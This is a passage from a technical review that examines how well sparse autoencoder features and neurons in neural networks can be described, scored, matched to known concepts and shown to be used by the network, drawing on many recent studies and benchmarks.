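This matters little for comparing two descriptions, but it matters a great deal if a reader takes "this latent represents deception" to mean that the latent is active on all and only the texts about deception. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied that stricter standard to the neuron descriptions OpenAI generated with GPT-4 and found high error rates in even the most confident ones.

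### Vague descriptions and unstable scores

Some descriptions barely exclude anything. Paulo and colleagues publish a sample of descriptions not selected for quality. One reads, in part, "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", and scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing gives 0.5. Another, for feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence, scored 0.95 and 0.88. A vague description loses points only if the inactive passages include some that it wrongly fits. Random passages often don't include such close alternatives, and Paulo and colleagues say the choice of inactive passages needs more work.

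Descriptions also depend on which examples the describing model sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the examples that activated the feature most strongly, it wrote concise descriptions that excluded inactive passages well but missed much of the weaker activity. With examples from the whole range of activation strengths, the descriptions covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A single short description may also be the wrong format. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) points out that many SAE descriptions still mix several concepts, although the usual methods assume one concept per unit.

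A low score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless, either. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the network produce words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

The describing model has less influence than one might expect once it is fairly capable. Paulo and colleagues found that larger models wrote better descriptions, but that those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than Llama's, and both scored about as well as human ones. That concerns averages, however. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether individual latents keep their scores when someone changes an arbitrary part of the procedure. They used about 250 active latents from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and calculated

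$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between latents}}{\text{variance between latents} + \text{variance within latents}}$$

A value of 1 means that every latent keeps the same score across conditions, and a value near 0 means that a latent's score under one condition is almost no help in predicting its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

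| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples from one source | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the same description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

If scores change when the text comes from a different source, the difference may be real, since a latent can have a clear role in program code and none in encyclopedia articles. Scores should change very little on a new sample from the same source, but simulation scores had almost no reliability across such samples. The ten latents with the highest simulation or detection scores on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another no more than expected by chance. Fuzzing scores had low reliability after a mere rewording,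 which is also a bad sign and is hard to reconcile with fuzzing's relatively good agreement with human ratings.

The average scores hardly changed, with mean detection on Pythia staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text sources. An average over a few hundred latents can therefore be repeatable even when the ranking of those latents is close to random. Each source supplied only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, and larger samples might give steadier results. But on this evidence, one high score is not enough to single out a latent as especially meaningful. Small differences between SAE designs are doubtful too, because the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores and the SAE design for less than 7%.

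### How clearly people see a pattern

A description can fail because the latent has no pattern or because the model described the pattern badly. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing whether people can recognise the pattern from examples alone, without the description.

Most of the large human studies concern vision models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine models, using the networks' own units rather than SAE latents. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better on units from newer or larger models than on units from GoogLeNet, an early design.

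In that version, the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activity. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply. The units' activity tapered off smoothly, so a separate kind of image at the extreme is unlikely to explain the drop. People had learned what the strongest examples looked like, but not how the unit behaved more generally.

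*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used the same task to compare neurons with extracted features. The 481 participants saw examples from one type of unit or the other. The features came from non-negative matrix factorization, another way to rebuild activations from a small set of parts. In the image classifier ResNet50, accuracy was 83.5% for the extracted features and 78.8% for neurons. Participants could sometimes succeed by ruling out an object, for example by seeing that the unit wasn't about monkeys, so the researchers reran the experiment with similar objects in both sets of examples. The gap widened, with accuracy at 85.1% for features and 76.2% for neurons. In a second network, VGG16, accuracy was 81.5% for features and 77.1% for neurons. This is good evidence that extraction can make units clearer to people, but the advantage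 was modest, and the control for ruling out objects was only partly successful.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), the same team later measured how much this shortcut helps. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, though they should have had to guess. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new baselines, the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23.

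They then designed tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option, and used them on SAE features from six vision models. In one task, participants saw where a feature was active in nine images and clicked where they expected it to be active in a new one. The median score, on a scale where 50 is chance, ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a conventionally trained classifier. In another task, participants described the feature and rated their own confidence. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, the model with the lowest location score, so people's confidence that they understand a feature is poor evidence that they do. The features tested were among the most important for classifying particular images, so the scores may not hold for a typical feature.

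Paulo and Belrose (2025) used an intruder test for language models in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The judge sees four passages that activate a latent at a similar strength and one that doesn't activate it, and has to pick the odd one out. A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time. On 56 latents from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the top of the latent's activation range. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Latents therefore vary a great deal in clarity, and for most of them people do better than chance but still make mistakes.

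The human judges were the two researchers, so other readers might do worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs and tended to be lower, so the model is unlikely to have relied on patterns too obscure for people. Intruder tests can also contain errors and shortcuts. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a protein model, the supposed intruder activated the latent in 5.8% of trials. The judge was right 48% of the time when the intruder stood out by its number of marked positions, and 32% of the time when it didn't.

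### Do extracted features still score better than neurons?

Paulo and colleagues scored neurons and SAE latents with the same pipeline, and the latents scored much higher. The neurons' scores rose when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token, but remained well below the latents' scores. Together with the vision results and the blind readings by Bricken and colleagues, this made a strong case for extracting features.

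In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire challenged the assumption behind that case, that neurons are too tangled to describe. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much newer model, and replaced the single look at 40 examples with AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron before describing it. They evaluated the descriptions in four ways:

- Detection: a judge model predicts whether a passage will make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
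- Mode classification: this concerns a neuron's "modes", the distinct roles it plays in the network's computation, and the assignment of its firings to them. Most neurons had one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- Simulation: a model predicts the neuron's strength from the description, and the researchers put the predictions in place of the real values. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be undone.
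- Input synthesis: a model writes text from the description. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative of these because it weighs errors by their effect on the network, not just their number. Paulo and Belrose report that an earlier attempt to run a network on predicted SAE activity had mostly negative results. But replacing a whole layer of latents is much harder than replacing one neuron, so this doesn't show that descriptions work better for neurons than for latents.

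The 95% figure has the same base-rate problem. Neurons in this model have most of their influence when their activity is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. If a neuron fired strongly on 3% of passages, and the judge were right 95% of the time on both firing and non-firing passages, 37% of the firings the judge predicted would be real. That is far better than in the earlier example, partly because firing is 30 times more common here. Using random text as the alternative also makes the judge's task easier.

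Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. Such baselines are essential because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. They would be especially useful for input synthesis. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) describes a language model trained to write text that strongly activates any direction it is given. For a related Qwen model, its text activated 89% of SAE latents that it had not seen in training, and matched unseen activations better than text found by searching a corpus. Written text can therefore outperform corpus text for many kinds of direction, so this result for neurons wouldn't show that they are special. The Goodfire test is harder in one respect, because the writer has only a short description to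 work from.

Other recent work supports neurons on different grounds. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that tracing a computation takes no more neurons than SAE latents. This result concerns how many parts are needed, not how easy each is to describe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally performed better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

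The Goodfire results show that good descriptions of neurons' strong activity are possible, and that low scores in earlier studies were partly due to weak methods. They don't show that neurons can be described as well as SAE latents, whose scores might also rise if agents experimented on them. Paulo and colleagues' comparison is still better evidence about which scores higher because it used one method for both, but its descriptions came from a 2024 model that could only read examples. A fair comparison would have the same agents describe neurons and SAE latents from the same network, then test the descriptions on the same passages. It should also include random directions. Heap and colleagues got similar scores from untrained networks, so high scores alone don't establish that training produced the units.

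The choice of passages could still decide the result. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of a network should be judged on unfamiliar inputs, because interpretability is meant to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The post proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with one clear role in ordinary text might have a different one in these inputs.

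The objection applies equally to SAE latents. In one dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in their 10 million tokens of web text. Only 1% were inactive on a dataset closer to the one used in training. The web text sample would have left about 18,000 more latents without a score than the second dataset. Even a latent that is active in both samples can look simple in one and mixed in the other.

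## Do features recover answers that are already known?

An auto-interpretability score measures how well a description fits a given latent, so it can't show what a dictionary has missed. In other tests, researchers start with known answers. They either build artificial activations from directions they chose or collect real inputs that people have labelled, and then check whether any latents correspond to those directions or labels.

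### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. They built each activation by choosing features at random, scaling each by a random strength close to 1, and adding them up.

About 20 features were present at a time. The researchers trained four SAE designs on these activations and gave each the correct settings of 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active on each input.

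The measure of recovery was the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest decoder vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. With 3,200 vectors in 100 dimensions, even a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its closest vector, so only much higher values are evidence of recovery.

In the first setting, all features were equally common. The TopK design, which keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

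The second setting was more realistic because some features were far more common than others, with the most common appearing in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. As mentioned earlier, three designs explained about 71% of the variance here but recovered only 7–9% of the features. TopK explained about as much variance but recovered 43% of the features, roughly five times as many.

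The recovered features were almost all common ones, and some arithmetic explains why. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale covering 4.3 powers of ten. The most common fraction $q$ of the features therefore accounts for this share of all appearances:

$$\text{share} \approx 1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

The top 9% of true features account for 59% of appearances, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. The rarer half accounts for only 0.7%. Since each appearance adds about the same amount of variance, an SAE that ignored the rarer half would lose less than 1% of the variance. It can lower its loss by using the latents it would have needed for those features to reconstruct the common ones more exactly. This is a serious weakness if the features a researcher most wants to find, such as signs of dangerous behaviour, are rare.

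*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with more structure, containing 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can appear only together with a more general one, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features.

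The test treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's activity that occurs when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average of about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the SAEs missed some of the available information.

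Korznikov and colleagues had argued that more realistic data could only make recovery harder. These results look better than theirs, and Matryoshka, one of the worst designs in their test, is the best in this one. But the two tests differ in more than realism. The average feature in SynthSAEBench has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.36 for random directions in their smaller space, so its features interfere less. Its rarest features appear about once in 2,000 activations rather than once in 300,000. Its scores also cover only features that some latent has matched, so the 12,000 or more unmatched features don't lower them. How much an SAE recovers and which design is best depend on assumptions that no one can yet check in a real network.

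In both tests, though, reconstruction was a poor guide to recovery. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best recovery despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse.

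In both tests, the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction, so an SAE that succeeds could still fail on a real network whose features aren't all single directions. An SAE that fails even under these conditions is unlikely to do well on a real network.

### Sparse probing

No one has a list of a real network's true features, but people can label whether an input contains a given concept. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict such a label from an activation, usually by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's numbers into a probability. A sparse probe predicts the label from at most *k* latents instead. Researchers typically compute each latent's average activity on inputs with and without the concept, keep the *k* latents with the largest differences, train a classifier on them, and test it on new inputs. With *k* = 1, the test measures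 how well a single latent matches the concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test on a widely used dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The test used five datasets, with labels such as a person's profession or the language of a text. On average, the best single latent predicted the correct label 72% of the time, and five latents together did so 85% of the time. So for many of these concepts, no single latent is a close match, and several latents each carry part of the information.

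Chanin also used SynthSAEBench to check the probing test. He trained 35 SAEs on it and compared their probing scores with how closely their decoder vectors matched the true directions. The rank correlation between this match and single-latent accuracy was 0.70 for features common enough that the dictionary had room for them and 0.01 for features too rare to have a latent, which is the pattern a valid test should show. But when the probe could use 16 latents, accuracy was above 99% for almost every SAE, although the average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so a group of wrong latents can evidently predict a label almost perfectly.

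Another common benchmark did worse on this check. It measures how far switching off certain latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier. When Chanin tested it on a perfect dictionary made from the true directions, that dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 imperfect ones.

Large dictionaries have an advantage in sparse probing whether or not their latents are meaningful, because one of tens of thousands of arbitrary directions may happen to separate the two groups. Testing on separate inputs guards against a latent that fitted the training examples by luck, but a direction that really does separate the groups would still pass. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones.

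### Matching groups of latents to human labels

Klotz and colleagues designed a test that corrects for this problem. They trained SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using two collections of photographs that people had already annotated. One shows birds, annotated with 312 attributes such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and the other shows everyday scenes with labelled objects.

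They record only whether a latent is active on each image, not how strongly. For each attribute, they build a group of up to three latents. They first pick the latent that best matches the annotation, then set aside the images on which it is active and pick the latent that best matches the attribute on the rest. The group counts as active on an image if any of its latents is active. They stop adding latents when another one no longer improves the group's F1 score.

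Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. One latent is active on 60 of them and on 10 birds without striped bellies, which gives an F1 of 0.71. A second is active on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 5 more birds without striped bellies. Together, the two latents cover 90 striped birds with 15 false positives, and F1 rises to 0.88.

The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. To correct for the advantage of large dictionaries, the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

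A group could still match an attribute because of something that usually accompanies it, such as a background. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator edit photographs so that only one attribute changed, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, and they removed failed edits by hand. For the attribute the edit adds, each image pair scores +1 if the matching group goes from inactive to active, −1 if it goes from active to inactive, and 0 if it doesn't change. The researchers average these scores over all pairs, do the same for the attribute the edit removes, and subtract the second average from the first.

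For example, if the groups for added attributes switch on in 30 of 100 pairs and off in 5, their average is 0.25. If the groups for removed attributes switch off in 25 pairs and on in 5, their average is −0.20. The attribute-perturbation score is the difference between these averages, 0.45, out of a maximum of 2. Because the test changes the image and not the latent, it shows whether a group follows the attribute, but not whether the network uses the group.

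Both scores passed a basic check. For an untrained SAE and for random activity, the matching score fell clearly and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. Three existing measures were less reliable. One barely changed when the SAE was untrained, another failed the check on the birds but not on the everyday scenes, and the third gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

The researchers then compared dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the perturbation score eventually fell for three of the four designs as dictionaries grew, though matching did not get worse. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderately sized dictionaries are the most interpretable.

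Larger dictionaries may contain more latents that correlate with an attribute without representing it. They may also contain narrower latents, such as one for spots on a particular kind of bird, which would match the photographs well but miss some of the edited images. Narrower latents would fit these labels less well but would not necessarily be less meaningful. The dictionaries were also tiny compared with those used for language models, so the best sizes here provide little evidence about dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents.

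### Feature absorption

Spelling provides unambiguous labels for testing features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have latents for the first letter of a word. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and a linear probe classified it correctly.

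A different latent was active on "short" in its various forms. Its decoder vector was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent's, but this latent was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. The researchers prompted the model to give the word's first letter and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the S direction from this latent before switching it off.

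In what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, and the general latent then stays inactive in cases that fit its label.

Absorption lowers the training loss because one merged latent has a smaller penalty than two separate ones, as in the tennis finals example. Separate latents could still be better overall in that example, because tennis and finals can occur apart. But "short" always starts with S, so one latent can represent both the word and its first letter without losing anything. Absorption also helps in SAEs that limit the number of active latents, because merging two leaves room for another.

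In an artificial test with four features, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only together with another, absorption appeared. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

To measure absorption in language models, they looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for that letter was active. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and pointed partly in the probe's direction. These conditions exclude cases where the effect is spread across several latents or where the main latent is only weakened. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones for two other language models, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries.

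Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a concept divides along a recognisable line. For example, one dictionary had separate latents for words starting with "L" and with "l", and a probe using both could still detect the letter. Absorption is a worse problem because its exceptions look arbitrary. The "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short", so reading only the texts that activate it won't reveal the exception, and neither will testing a description only on those texts.

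Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found a milder form of absorption in SAEs for image models. In this soft absorption, if one latent represents tennis and another represents tennis rackets, both are active on a picture of a racket, but the tennis latent tends to be weaker when the racket latent is stronger. Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first latents in the dictionary to rebuild activations without the rest, reduced the original form of absorption but remained prone to the soft form.

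A weak general latent isn't always a fault. As Grandien and colleagues point out, a model may be surer that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. Their evidence is therefore about averages over many images, and it depends on how they classified latents as general or specific. They paired latents largely by how often they were active together, so pairs with severe absorption would tend to drop out of the analysis.

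### Simple probes often detect concepts better

No SAE latent detected first letters as well as an ordinary probe did. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets and the names of basketball players.

The researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had other tools. For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods on one set of examples and tested it on another. They then repeated the process with probes on up to 128 SAE latents added to the options. They chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test examples fell slightly.

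SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when training sets were as small as two examples, when classes were very unequal, or when up to half the labels were flipped at random. The researchers tested these conditions because SAEs might be expected to help most when labelled data are poor, since a dictionary of ready-made concepts should leave less to learn.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they copied this approach, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

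SAE probes also generalized worse to test inputs that differed from the training inputs. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Unlike the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which was active in many languages, this one represents an English expression rather than the concept of a living room.

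According to Chanin, a 2025 report from Google DeepMind also found that SAEs did worse than simple probes on a safety-related task. The company's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

These results are strong evidence against using SAE latents as detectors when labelled examples are available, but weaker evidence that the latents are meaningless. An ordinary probe can use everything in an activation and is trained for one concept, while an SAE discards some information and is trained without labels. On SynthSAEBench, probes beat SAEs even though every true feature was a direction. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

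### Searching for concepts no one has named

Peng and colleagues reply that such comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Probing requires the researcher to supply the concept, and they argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher is still trying to find it. For example, someone who wants to know why some headlines attract more readers can't train a probe for the answer without first guessing it.

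In one study they describe, by a team that overlaps with their own, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and turned the latents' descriptions into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses held up statistically than those from other methods, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Other researchers used SAEs to compare two versions of a language model and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.

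A latent used in this way doesn't have to be a reliable detector. Once researchers have used it to find a concept, they can label the headlines for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. The new labels will include any examples the latent misses because of absorption.

This is a good answer to the probing results, but it has limits. Checking a hypothesis catches false discoveries, but it won't tell the researcher when a dictionary has no latent for a rare concept, as happened with most rare features in the artificial tests. A successful hypothesis about headlines also doesn't show that the language model uses the pattern. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem, and they don't rule out that better SAEs will become competitive there.

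Known answers can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard dataset of grammar judgements. Many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels, and on those sentences the latent matched the vote considerably more often than a probe trained on the labels did. An ordinary probe also helped to reveal the errors, so the SAE wasn't essential. Still, a low match with the labels would have been misleading evidence against this latent.

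Most latents have no label to compare with. Even if Klotz and colleagues had found a separate group of three latents for each of the 312 bird attributes, at least 3,160 of the 4,096 latents in their largest dictionary would not have affected the matching score. Some of these may respond to differences between birds that the annotators didn't record, and others to nothing coherent. We can't tell which are which from the lack of a label, since a feature can be real without having a name, as the chemical regularity in the protein-folding network was.

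## Does the network use the features?

Suppose a latent is active on almost every German text and on almost nothing else. It would do well on any test that relies on descriptions or labels. But the latent may respond to umlauts, while the network recognises German from common words such as "und" and would behave the same without the latent. To find out whether the network uses the latent, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output. They can switch it off, turn it up, or give it the value it has on a different input.

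### Switching latents off

The obvious way to ablate a latent is to set it to zero, rebuild the activation with the decoder and pass the result on to the next layer. But this makes two changes at once, because the rebuilt activation also lacks everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues avoided this in their experiments on Claude by recording the reconstruction error before the edit and adding it back afterwards. If the edit changes latent $j$ from $z_j$ to $z'_j$, the network then receives

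$$x' = x + (z'_j - z_j)\,d_j$$

In the earlier three-neuron example, the activation was (2.1, 0.9, 1.0) and latent 4 had strength 1.5 along (0, 0.6, 0.8). Switching the latent off and using the reconstruction alone gives (2.0, 0, 0). Adding back the error of (0.1, 0, −0.2) gives (2.1, 0, −0.2), which differs from the original activation only by the latent's contribution.

The difference can be large. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, edited latents in models that write reports on chest X-rays. When they blended the edited reconstruction into the activation, the reports got much worse once it made up a quarter or more of the mix. When they added only the change due to the edit, a combined measure of report quality improved by 5% to 17% in three models. Anyone who had tried only the first method could have blamed the latents for damage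 the autoencoder caused.

If an ablation has no effect, the network may still use the concept. Other latents may also represent it, as when the latent for "short" took over part of the role of the "starts with S" latent. The concept may also remain in the error that the researchers added back.

### An ablation test with matched controls

A harmful ablation is also hard to interpret on its own, because removing almost anything may do some damage. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, published in July, therefore compared the latents they were interested in with similar ones chosen at random. They gave Gemma 2 2B four tasks:

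- copying the word that had followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence
- giving the label that the prompt had attached to certain words
- completing rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a"
- translating single words.

The researchers used three SAE designs, each with about 65,000 latents. For each task and design, they selected the latents that were active at the final token on at least 90% of examples and in nearly all groups of prompts. This left between 4 and 78 latents per set. They then switched off the whole set, keeping the reconstruction error in place. They counted only examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall.

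For each control, they switched off the same number of other latents that were active about as often and, on average, about as strongly, and repeated this with 20 random sets. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with the average drop for the controls in brackets.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 4.3 (1.7) | 34.9 (4.3) | 35.7 (4.2) |
| Labels | 23.5 (6.6) | 81.6 (6.4) | 80.1 (5.3) |
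| Invented rules | 28.7 (5.6) | 52.9 (4.3) | 82.1 (7.9) |
| Translation | 10.1 (1.3) | 27.1 (1.8) | 34.0 (2.5) |

In all 12 task–architecture combinations, removing the selected latents did more damage than the average control. The controls rule out the explanation that removing any equally large set of highly active latents would do the same damage. They matter most for the smallest effect, a 4.3-point drop, because removing any such set could account for about two fifths of it.

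However, the controls match the selected latents one at a time, not the size of their combined change. Switching off 20 latents of strength 1 moves the activation by about 4.5 if their decoder vectors are at right angles, but by 20 if the vectors all point the same way. A selected set with related vectors could therefore cause a larger disturbance than its controls. The controls also can't show that the latents are specific to a task. Some of the same latents appeared in several tasks, so they may have a function that is necessary for many kinds of prompt. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that every latent in a set is necessary. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that this model uses some small groups of latents, at least in the one layer they studied.

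### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

If a feature represents a particular fact, changing it should change that fact and nothing else. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this into a test. They gave a model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced the value of the supposed continent feature with its value on a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". With the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The *cause* score is the share of prompts on which the target fact changes as intended, and the *isolation* score is the share on which other facts stay the same. The overall score is their average:

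$$\text{disentanglement} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

On Llama 2 7B, SAE latents scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new prompts. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40%. The best method, which learned its directions from examples of the desired changes, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. An edit that did nothing would score 50%, because the test uses facts that the model already knows, so cause would be 0 and isolation 100%. The SAE edits were therefore slightly worse than leaving the model alone. Reconstruction error may be partly responsible, since Huang and colleagues did not add it back and warn that it makes the SAE less faithful to the model.

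A method can also fail because of how the model stores facts. All five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, so the model may not store these facts separately.

More recent SAE results are better. *SAEBench*'s version of the test trains a mask that selects which latents to transfer from Tokyo to Paris. Chanin used it to measure an overall score of 0.706 and a cause score of 0.676 for a widely used Gemma 2 2B dictionary, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. Together, the selected latents can therefore change one fact fairly selectively. But when Hoang and colleagues used this procedure to find latents for a city's country, it selected 2,828 to 12,900 of about 65,000, depending on the SAE design, although many of these were active on only a few of the prompts. A good RAVEL score therefore doesn't show that any single latent is the network's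 unit for "country". Korznikov and colleagues also got comparable scores from partly random autoencoders.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) applied the same idea to intermediate steps in reasoning. In one test, the model adds 17 and 25, which requires carrying a 1. The researchers replace the supposed "carry" features with their values from 30 + 47, which requires no carrying. If they have found the right features, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Averaged over layers, Llama 3.1 8B gave the predicted answer 54% of the time when the researchers used directions learned for this purpose, 47% when they used selected neurons, and 38% when they used selected SAE latents. Across the whole benchmark, SAE latents were no better than neurons.

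### Latents that detect and latents that drive

The inputs that activate a latent can differ from the outputs it promotes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles separately in Gemma 2. They first applied the model's output weights to each latent's decoder vector to find the 20 tokens it promotes most directly. The *input score* is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are among these 20.

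For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the latent up strongly. They looked at whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest as the next word and calculated

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{\text{vocabulary size}}\right) \times \text{probability}$$

The output score is the increase in $P$ due to the intervention. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both.

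One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score near zero. When the researchers turned up this latent, the model didn't write about primary things. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". At a moderate strength, it made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a higher strength, the model repeated "hair".

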